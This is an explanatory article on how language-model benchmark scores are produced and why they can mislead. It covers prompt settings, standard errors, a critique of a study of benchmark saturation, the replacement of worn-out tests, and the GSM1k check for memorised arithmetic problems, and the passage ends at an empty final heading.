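# Benchmark saturation, few-shot and zero-shot reporting, and the hype around new AI models

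## What a benchmark score is and how it is produced

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks in the news test large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. Developers use these scores to choose between training methods, and customers use them to choose between products. People repeat the benchmark score more than any other figure when a company announces a model or a rumour about one spreads.

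A benchmark score depends on both the model and how the test was run, and changing the wording of the prompt can move the score by tens of points. A benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve, because once the best models all score near the top, the gaps between them are too small to rank them.

### From question to mark

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One of the paper's sample questions, slightly reworded here, uses made-up units: if 4 daps are worth 7 yaps, and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, how many daps are worth 42 baps? The right answer is 40, option C.

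A program called the evaluation code turns this question into a mark. It builds a text called the prompt and sends it to the model. It then works out which option the model chose, compares that with the answer key, and records a 1 or a 0. The score is the average of these marks over all the questions, though marks can also be averaged by subject first. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that averaging the 57 subject scores, instead of averaging over all questions, shifts MMLU results by several points.

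Working out which option the model chose is the awkward step. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and took the most likely letter as its choice, instead of letting the model write an answer. This suits a base model, which has been through only the first and largest round of training and may not reply in a tidy format. The other way is to let the model write freely and then search its text for an answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers mostly use probabilities while a model is still in that first round, and written answers once later training has taught it to respond to questions.

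The rules for finding an answer in a model's output can be crude. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used code that took the first capital letter in the answer text. For arithmetic, it took the first number, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. On StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions, their model scored 12.7% when the prompt used one phrase to ask for the answer and 54.3% when it used another. Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figure probably reflects badly formatted answers more than a lack of knowledge.

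### The same question in three prompts

The usual names for prompts come from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt holds the question and instructions but no solved examples:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers)
about high school mathematics.

Suppose 4 daps are worth 7 yaps and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps.
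How many daps are worth 42 baps?
(A) 28  (B) 21  (C) 40  (D) 30
Answer:
```

A few-shot prompt, or k-shot prompt, also holds k solved examples. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change. With two examples the prompt looks like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers)
about high school mathematics.

What is 15% of 80?
(A) 8  (B) 12  (C) 15  (D) 20
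Answer: B

A train covers 150 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed in km/h?
(A) 50  (B) 60  (C) 70  (D) 75
Answer: D

Suppose 4 daps are worth 7 yaps and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps.
How many daps are worth 42 baps?
(A) 28  (B) 21  (C) 40  (D) 30
Answer:
```

The two examples help a base model by showing that a single letter should follow the word "Answer". They contain nothing about daps.

A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers:

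```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers)
about high school mathematics.

Suppose 4 daps are worth 7 yaps and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps.
How many daps are worth 42 baps?
(A) 28  (B) 21  (C) 40  (D) 30
Answer: Let's think step by step.
```

A good reply would reason that 42 baps is 14 × 3 baps, so it is worth 14 × 5 = 70 yaps, and that 70 yaps is 10 × 7 yaps, so it is worth 10 × 4 = 40 daps. Kojima and colleagues then sent the model's reasoning back to it, followed by a phrase to prompt the final letter. Newer prompts often combine these two steps by telling the model to reason and then end with a fixed sentence that the code can find.

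Chain of thought is a separate setting from the number of examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, produced it with few-shot prompts whose examples included worked solutions; Kojima and colleagues needed only the one sentence in the prompt above. They also ran a single OpenAI model under all four combinations on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems in words:

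| Prompt | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Eight-shot | 15.6% | 48.7% |

If one company published the bottom right figure and a rival published the top left, their scores would differ by 38 points even though both came from the same model. Reporting has since become more uniform. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says that few-shot prompts are very rare for models that have finished training and that zero-shot prompts have been the norm since early 2025. Older scores and scores for base models still come from few-shot prompts.

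Another setting is the number of attempts. Models normally choose each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In a majority vote over k samples, the model answers k times and the code marks only the most common answer. This is written maj@k or, loosely, CoT@k. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the daps question, C, in half of its attempts and spreads the rest over the other three letters. A single attempt is right half the time, while a vote over 40 attempts is right almost every time. Voting also makes a wrong answer more likely to be marked if the model gives it most often.

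On balance, voting improves scores. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) found that voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, from 35.8% to 48.3%. Programming tests often use a more generous rule, pass@k, which credits the model if any of its k attempts succeeds.

The layout of the questions also affects the score, in ways that are hard to predict. Biderman and colleagues tested an open model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on the easier part of a science test called ARC. It scored 72.4% when the code compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, but 26.5%, about what guessing would score, when the prompt listed the options and the model had to pick a letter. Another open model, Mistral-7B, did much better with the lettered layout, scoring 72.4% on the harder part of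 ARC compared with 50.1% using the other layout, so neither layout is neutral.

Such choices can reverse a ranking. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. It used two set-ups, both with five-shot prompts, which differed in layout and in how the code computed and combined the scores. The order of the models was largely reversed between the two set-ups, and the model that came first under one came last under the other.

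### How much of a score is chance

Suppose the set-up is beyond reproach. There is still luck in which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the test-makers could have used. The standard error is then the expected size of the chance variation in a score that comes from using a limited number of questions. For a score s, written as a fraction, on n questions with right-or-wrong marks, it is

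SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

The margin of error is wider when comparing two models because both scores are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 5 points. A lead of 84% to 80% on a 500-question test therefore does not show at the 95% level that the first model is better.

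The five-point threshold is cautious because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Miller therefore recommends comparing them question by question, which removes some of the random variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, did this for a very large number of model pairs and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model alone. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 5 points to about 3.5. A proper paired test needs both models' results on every question, but a reader who has only a table of averages can still use the rule of thumb as a rough check.

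Whether a lead is statistically significant depends heavily on the number of questions. In Miller's made-up example, a lead of 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems is significant, but a lead of 3.1 points on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval is not. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, the true standard error can be three times as large as the formula gives. The formula also understates the uncertainty on small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using it below a few hundred questions. For example, it gives a standard error of zero for a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly.

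Running the test again also changes the score. Lambert's team measured a typical variation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Lambert's rule is to treat a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise. None of these margins includes the effects of changing the prompt or layout, which can be far larger, as the ARC results show.

### Other reasons a score can mislead

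A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so close together, near the highest score reached, that it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents an index to measure saturation, and uses the term "stagnation" when the leading models are level but still below the ceiling. The ceiling is seldom 100%. Lambert puts it at 90 to 95% for most tests, because answer keys contain mistakes.

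Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen by accident when developers scrape the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists benchmark files, and blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce the problems, as accidental sources. It also lists deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Filters that look for matching strings of words can miss a paraphrase.

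Tuning toward a benchmark covers any choice of data, training, prompt or software that a developer makes because it raises that benchmark's score, whether or not test questions leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the slang term "benchmaxxing" for tuning that uses no test questions, such as writing similar problems for practice. Biderman and colleagues describe people who trained models to fit the separator characters in one leaderboard's prompts, which is of no use outside that leaderboard. Practice problems are harder to judge, because training on them may improve the skill as well as the score. Lambert defends training on the official practice sets of two mathematics benchmarks, at least for a developer that does not report those scores, because they are good data. The cleanest check is a held-out test, whose questions the developer has not seen.

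A scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and retries during a task. Lambert cites an extreme example from one environment in the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no scaffold and 97.1% with a hand-made one. Developers have a fair reason to use their own scaffolds, since they train their models inside them and a model may perform below its ability in someone else's.

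### Where readers meet a score

Most people first see a benchmark score in a developer's launch table, which compares its new model with rivals. The new model's score is self-reported, meaning the developer measured and published it itself. Biderman and colleagues write that evaluations "are advertisements", given the money at stake.

Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, gives an example from OpenAI's 2024 launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI's table compared the model's MMLU score of 88.7%, obtained with chain of thought, with rivals' scores obtained without it. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. With 14,079 questions, the standard error at that level is only about 0.3 points, so the 1.5-point difference is unlikely to be luck, but it came from the prompt rather than a better model. Chan does not attribute all such exaggeration to deceit and still considers a large gap good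 evidence.

The second place is an independent evaluator's page, where an outside group runs many models through the same evaluation code. This removes the most obvious unfairness, but Lambert reports that a thorough run of a modern test suite can cost more than $100,000. Many companies also withhold the probabilities that some scoring methods need. A uniform set-up may still suit one model better than another, as the lettered layout suited Mistral-7B.

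The third is a leak or a rumour, such as a screenshot of a results table for a model that nobody outside the company can run. A leaked figure may be accurate, but without the prompt, the number of attempts and the scaffold, a reader cannot compare it with other scores and may not be able to tell whether the test was run.

A percentage looks equally exact in all of these places. When does a higher number mean a better model?

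## A study of 60 benchmarks: how many still separate the best models

A higher score can indicate a better model only while the benchmark still separates the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues checked this for 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 of them, nearly half, as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends heavily on the adjustable settings in the formula used to measure saturation.

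### Choosing and describing the benchmarks

The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other large developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept a benchmark if at least five reports used it, its documentation was public, its scoring rule was clear, it used only text, and it had a leaderboard (a public table of models' scores) with enough recent results. The last condition ruled out BIG-Bench, a well-known collection of hundreds of tasks. A search of highly cited papers added only two more benchmarks. The researchers then picked some by hand, because certain types, such as multilingual tests, were too rare to compare.

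The "nearly half" figure therefore applies to popular tests that developers like to quote, not to benchmarks in general. These tests are the more useful group for someone reading launch tables.

Twenty-three researchers then recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its release date, the number of questions, who wrote them, the languages, whether the answers are public, and any known faults. A second person reviewed each entry. The researchers also recorded the five best models and their scores, but these data are weaker because a benchmark may have several leaderboards with different prompts or graders, and many leaderboards leave out new models. The team preferred prominent, recent and verified leaderboards, but they acknowledge that inconsistencies remain. A top-five list may therefore mix set-ups, and a change of set-up can move a score by more than the gap between the leading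 models.

### Saturated or only stuck

The paper distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score about the same but still fall short of the maximum achievable score. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, as an example of stagnation that can end when a new kind of model arrives.

A benchmark has nothing left to measure once every leading model scores 99%, but one where they all score 40% may start separating models again if somebody finds a better approach.

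The index can't show whether models are near a benchmark's ceiling, because for most benchmarks nobody knows where the ceiling is. The researchers use the best score so far as a stand-in, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. The index therefore measures only how tightly the top models cluster. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, gets an index of 0.99 out of 1 although its best models score only about 79%. The researchers themselves describe that case as stagnation. Strictly, the study found only that the leading models score close together on 29 of 60 benchmarks, whether near the top of the scale or well below it.

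### The index, step by step

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the five best models score 81%, 80.5%, 80%, 79.5% and 79%. The calculation runs as follows.

1. Take the spread between the first and fifth scores: 0.81 − 0.79 = 0.02. The three scores in between play no part.
2. Replace the number of questions with an "effective size", its square root: √500 ≈ 22.4.
3. Compute the standard error of the difference with that size: √(0.81 × 0.19 / 22.4 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 22.4) ≈ 0.120, or 12 percentage points.
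4. Divide the spread by the standard error: R = 0.02 / 0.120 ≈ 0.17.
5. Turn R into a number between 0 and 1: index = exp(−R²) ≈ 0.97.

An index near 1 means that the spread is small compared with the noise. The paper calls values below 0.01 very low, values up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and anything higher very high. It counts a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or above. This benchmark is well inside the top category.

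Most of this is standard, but step 2 treats a test of 500 questions as if it had 22. Using the real number of questions, with the same models and scores, cuts the standard error of the difference from 12 points to 2.5, raises R to 0.79, and lowers the index to about 0.54, which is only moderate.

The researchers use the square root of test size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the real sizes, the largest tests would show almost no error and look unsaturated however close the models were. This is partly justified, because noise from prompts and answer extraction does not shrink as a test grows, so the usual formula understates the error most on the largest tests. But the square root is a compromise between ignoring test size and using it in full, not an estimate of that noise. It also sets a demanding standard. At scores around 80%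 on a 500-question test, the top five models would have to spread over about 7 points for the index to fall below 0.7, compared with 1.5 points using the real size.

Comparing the models question by question would move the result again. Miller gives the standard error for such a paired comparison as

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks, which is positive when both tend to fail the same questions. A correlation of 0.5 matches Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons. It halves the variance, which is the square of the standard error. (Miller's own worked example says that it cuts the variance by a third, but that is a slip: the formula gives a half.) In the 500-question example, the standard error falls from 2.5 to 1.8 points and the index to 0.29.

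| How the noise is calculated | Standard error of the difference | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective size, √500 | 12.0 points | 0.17 | 0.97 | Very high |
| Real size, 500 | 2.5 points | 0.79 | 0.54 | Moderate |
| Real size, paired, r = 0.5 | 1.8 points | 1.12 | 0.29 | Low |

Akhtar and colleagues could not have made the paired calculation, since leaderboards usually publish only averages.

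The last row does not show that the benchmark separates the five models. The ordinary 95% rule, which the paper also states, requires R to be at least 1.96, and all three rows fall well short. Comparing only the best and worst of five models also makes differences look larger than they are. If all five were equally good, chance alone would give an average R of about 1.6, which corresponds to an index of about 0.07. The paper would call that "low" saturation, despite there being no difference between the models. The category names therefore only make sense alongside the paper's enlarged standard error. With the real number of questions, an index of 0.54 or 0.29 is still consistent with the models being equally good.

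### How far the count of 29 can be trusted

The paper works through five real benchmarks in enough detail for a reader to redo the calculations with the real number of questions. They include MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems; LiveCodeBench, a programming test; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts.

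| Benchmark | Questions | Spread of the top five | Published R | Published index | R with real size | Index with real size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.60 | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.30 | 0.92 (very high) | 1.40 | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.51 | 0.77 (high) | 2.88 | below 0.01 (very low) |
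| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.78 | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.15 | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 1.23 | 0.22 (low) | 8.70 | below 0.01 (very low) |

By the published figures, none of the five benchmarks passes the 1.96 rule. Even Humanity's Last Exam fails, though the paper presents it as a test that still separates models well. The paper also says TruthfulQA's spread exceeds the uncertainty, but the spread is 6.7 points and the published standard error is 8.6. With the real sizes, LiveBench and MATH-500 still fail, but the last three benchmarks separate the first model from the fifth, even under a stricter threshold of about 2.7 that accounts for choosing the highest and lowest of five scores.

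LiveCodeBench is the doubtful case among the 29 benchmarks counted as saturated. Its spread of 3.9 points on 1,000 questions is probably too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions. The spread could still come from differences in how the leaderboard ran the models, which neither version of the formula measures.

The conference version of the paper includes a check of this kind. Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index for all 60 benchmarks with other settings and compared the results with their own:

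| Change of setting | Rank correlation | Benchmarks in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Test size ignored | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Real test size | 0.92 | 18.3% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean both versions put the benchmarks in exactly the same order. The values of 0.88 to 0.92 are high, and the researchers reasonably conclude that the order is stable. A benchmark that the index puts far above another will probably stay above it if the settings change.

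With the real test sizes, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) keep their category and 49 change it. The paper describes most of the changes as moves to a neighbouring category, but three of the five benchmarks above move by two or three categories. Ignoring test size leaves 14 benchmarks in their original category, the same number that were already in the top category. Probably almost all the others moved up to the top category, since even Humanity's Last Exam would get an index of about 0.97.

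Using a benchmark's real size can only lower its index, while ignoring size can only raise it. The count of 29 is therefore one point in a wide range, and another defensible setting would have produced a different count. The study is safer to use for comparing types of benchmark than for estimating what share of them is saturated.

The formula also suits some of the 60 benchmarks better than others. It assumes that the score is an average of marks over a fixed set of questions, but the list includes Arena-Hard, where another model judges the answers. The researchers say such scores need their own estimates of error.

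### What goes with saturation

Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated. The share of saturated benchmarks is 42.9% among those from the most recent 24 months and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the average index rises from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend is not statistically significant on its own. With about twenty benchmarks in each group, the gap would be only two or three benchmarks. Even among the newest benchmarks, more than four in ten had already stopped separating the leading models by the paper's measure.

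The researchers suggest that age matters because developers keep optimising against the same fixed target, but they add that their data cannot show the cause. A simpler explanation is that older tests have easier questions because they were written for weaker models. If optimisation were the cause, the tests that developers report most often should be the most saturated, but the correlation between saturation and appearances in developers' reports is only 0.05. This is not strong evidence against optimisation, because most benchmarks in the sample had been used in at least five reports, which leaves few obscure ones for comparison.

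The team fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each property while holding the others fixed. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, and tests with more questions were less saturated. The model accounts for 88% of the variation in the index across the 60 benchmarks the team used to build it, but this doesn't show that it would predict saturation in new ones.

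The effect of test size is also partly circular, because the index is calculated partly from the number of questions. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which raises R and lowers the index even if the scores are identical. Some association between test size and the index would therefore appear in any data. The practical advice still holds, because a test with more questions can detect smaller differences.

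The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose makers keep the questions or answers secret. According to its abstract, hiding test data has "no protective effect". This sounds like the study's most surprising result, but the current version of the paper counts only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones, and four is too few to support the claim. (The conference version counted eight private benchmarks and reached the same conclusion.) Even if none of the four had been saturated and 29 of the 56 public ones had, chance alone would produce a split that favourable to private tests about 6% of the time, so a simple count would still have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

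The main reason to keep a benchmark private is to keep its questions out of the training data, which makes the scores more believable. Privacy can't prevent saturation, because the leading models can still all become good at the task. If five models tie at 95% on a private benchmark, it is saturated, even though the scores may well be genuine.

Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the best models when the team collected its data. The sample has 24 expert-written tests, 18 with questions from crowd workers, 13 that mixed human and automatic work, and 5 that were fully synthetic. However, the four groups differ a lot in age, and the crowdsourced tests are the oldest on average. The abstract of the conference version says without qualification that expert curation affects resilience to saturation, but the main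 text says only that it "may" help. Using experts is reasonable because they can write harder questions, but the study does not isolate the effect of expert writing.

Most of the other comparisons came to little:

| Property | Raw result | What weakens or explains it |
|---|---|---|
| English-only (44) or multilingual (16) | English-only tests more saturated | Multilingual tests are younger, at 33 months on average against 49 |
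| Multiple choice or similar (28), or free answers (31) | No meaningful difference | The groups are similar in age |
| Questions from a template (14) or not (46) | No significant difference | p = 0.10, with few templated tests |
| Known faults (40) or none (20) | Faulty tests more saturated | They are older, at 52 months against 31, and older tests have had more scrutiny |
| Number of citations | More-cited tests more saturated | Not significant after allowing for age |

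In this sample, tests with written answers were about as saturated as the rest. This is useful to know because people often blame saturation on multiple choice, which lets a model score points by guessing or elimination, and switching to written answers seems like an obvious fix.

### When saturation is good news

A benchmark may be saturated because models have improved at what it tests. When researchers published the mathematics problems behind MATH-500 in 2021, the best model in their paper, GPT-2, solved 6.9% of them. The top five in the saturation study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That one-point gap is too small to be a basis for choosing between models, but the rise from 7% to 99% is very large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself, and treat it as progress if the test validly measures a well-defined skill and the models are near the true ceiling for that skill.

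A saturated benchmark can also serve as a minimum standard. It can show that a small, cheap model scoring 70% is far behind the five best models, even though it cannot rank those five.

When a benchmark saturates, it is hard to tell whether the models have mastered the skill or only the test. The study's annotators marked MATH-500 as having contamination problems. The abstract of *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* attributes saturation both to models becoming more capable and to many of the datasets probably ending up in their training data. In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon argues that a benchmark is valid only for a particular system. A score of 95% from a model that has practised thousands of similar problems does not support the same conclusion as 95% from a model that has not. On this view, saturation is a reason to recheck what the score means as well as to write a harder test.

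One such check is to test models on new questions of the same kind, as researchers have done with the arithmetic test GSM8K. Another is to look at the marking, since faults in a test can cause a plateau. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, some tests rejected correct solutions. A third is to compare scores by subject. Two models can both score 90% on a broad exam, but if one fails mostly in law and the other mostly in chemistry, the second would be more useful to a law firm.

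These checks matter most where a score has official consequences. Akhtar and colleagues point out in their slides that regulators often cannot update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They consider a saturated test with known faults the worst case, because it suggests that a question about a model's abilities has been settled.

### What evaluators do with worn-out tests

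The usual response is to replace them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* is the methodology page of a company that runs many models through the same tests and combines the results into a single Intelligence Index. By late October 2026 the index consisted of nine tests, and the page listed another 14 as "legacy". The company had changed the line-up repeatedly during the year:

| Version in 2026 | Main tests removed | Main tests added |
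|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | Tests of business tasks, factual recall and research problems |
| 4.2, September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0, by late October | Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, AA-LCR, the first CritPt | HLE-Diamond, FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, a hard subset of CritPt v2 |

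VentureBeat explained the January change by saying that the leading models had become too good for the old tests to distinguish them. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for American school students. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test GPQA, still made up 6% of the index in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it in September, calling it an "exceptional" test "that has now been saturated". In the saturation study, its top five scores already ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives a saturation index in the high category.

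A benchmark on the legacy list is not always saturated. In several cases Artificial Analysis moved to a newer version of the same test, as with Terminal-Bench, which gives models tasks to complete through a computer's command line. The saturation study used Humanity's Last Exam as its example of a benchmark that was far from saturated, but within months Artificial Analysis had replaced the full exam with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions.

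Artificial Analysis has also moved towards private tests, with the stated aim of preventing gaming. This does not conflict with the study's finding that private tests saturate just as easily as public ones. Tests with private questions or answers made up about 20% of the index in June and 40% after the first September update. The company put the share at 45% in version 4.3, and the weights of these tests in version 5.0 add up to 60%.

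The new tests are much harder, but many are small. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and the CritPt subset has 40. Miller estimates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true 3-point difference four times out of five. Correcting the error in the variance lowers that to about 730. Only two of the nine current tests have 1,000 questions or more.

In GDP.pdf, for example, models answer professional questions from long documents and get credit only if an answer meets every criterion. When it was added to the index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%. But the test has only 100 tasks, so with one attempt per task the standard error of the 7-point gap between first and third would be about 6.4 points. The saturation index for these three scores is 0.89. Since the best model fails two tasks out of three,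 this is stagnation at most, and a larger set of tasks might well show a real difference.

Artificial Analysis runs each GDP.pdf task five times. Repeated attempts average out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of which tasks the test contains. In an example of Miller's, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding hundreds of expert-level tasks would reduce the remaining variance, but writing them is expensive.

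Replacing tests makes scores harder to compare over time. When version 4.0 of the index came out, the top score fell from 73 to about 50 because the tests had become harder. Raschka, who republishes the index in a gallery of models, therefore stores the date of each download and warns that differences in scores between versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Artificial Analysis says it held back updates during major model launches to keep the index stable, then brought some forward because models were improving so quickly.

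Another approach is to keep the old tests and connect them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. Any one test is informative over only part of the range, since a bad model and a terrible one may both score 0%, and two excellent ones may both score 99%. An easy test can separate the weaker models and a hard test the stronger ones, and results from models that have taken both link the two tests. The combined scale can track progress over many years, but it doesn't make a narrow lead at the top any more certain, because only the newest and hardest tests can still measure that lead.

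## GSM8K: do scores carry over to new questions?

In 2024, researchers wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to find out whether models had learned arithmetic or had only memorized the test questions. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while the leading models scored about the same on both.

### From hard to saturated in three years

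*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 math word problems, with 1,319 for testing and the rest for training. Even the largest models of 2021 did poorly on it. The team got better results by adding a verifier, a second model that rates many candidate solutions, and taking the top-rated one as the answer.

In 2022 the OpenAI model that Kojima and colleagues tested still scored between 10.4% and 48.7%, depending on the prompt. A year later, scores were much higher. Google's *Gemini*, the 2023 report on the company's models of that name, lists these among others:

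| Model | GSM8K | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 56.8% | 5-shot |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 5-shot |
| PaLM 2-L | 80.0% | 5-shot |
| Claude 2 | 88.0% | Zero-shot |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | Fine-tuned, 5-shot with chain of thought |
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | Majority vote over 32 samples |

The top three scores come from three different set-ups, so voting may explain part of Gemini Ultra's 2.4-point lead. By June 2024, the reported scores of top models were above 95%, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Scores that high left very little room to tell the models apart.

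### Writing a matched test

Zhang's team, at the data company Scale AI, suspected that some of these gains came from GSM8K questions in the training data. They paid people to write a new test, GSM1k, without any help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent a new one that took a set number of steps. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so at what price should he sell each share? (The answer is $44.)

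The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other workers solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded every problem where their answer differed from the intended one, which left 1,419. A quality audit reduced this to 1,375. Models tend to do worse with large numbers, so the team removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. The final test has 1,205 problems and cost around $180,000.

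The comparison only works if the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and asked them to find the odd one out. People were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. If anything, the new test is slightly easier.
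- They ran two older models whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference. This check is weak, because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either test.

### Which models dropped

The team ran 63 models on both tests, using a prompt with five solved examples from GSM8K's training set. They then repeated the runs with a second prompt, which used eight examples from outside GSM8K and a different phrase for giving the answer. The table shows a selection, with a minus sign where a model did better on the new test.

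| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
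| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

With the first prompt, the average drop over all 63 models was 2.1 points. For a model that scores about 75%, the 95% margin of error on the drop is 3.4 points. Seventeen models dropped by more than their margin, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such drops. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models dropped at almost every size.

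The evidence about any single model is weaker. With the second prompt, the average drop was 1.5 points and 12 models exceeded the margin. Only five did so with both prompts: Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd, Command, Phi-1.5 and Xwin-Math-13B. The pattern across model families is similar under both prompts, as Zhang and colleagues say, but the 6.2-point drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct may depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B's GSM8K score changed far more, from 18.7% with the first prompt to 76.0% with the second, probably because the evaluation code could not find its answers under the first.

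The leading models' scores hardly dropped on the new questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the models' developers were more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or the models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean toward better reasoning, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

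Memorisation can also add less to the scores of the best models. A model that can solve 93% of new problems can gain at most 7 points from having seen the old ones. The small drops therefore show that the leading models could do school arithmetic, though their training data may still have included the old problems.

### Signs of memorisation

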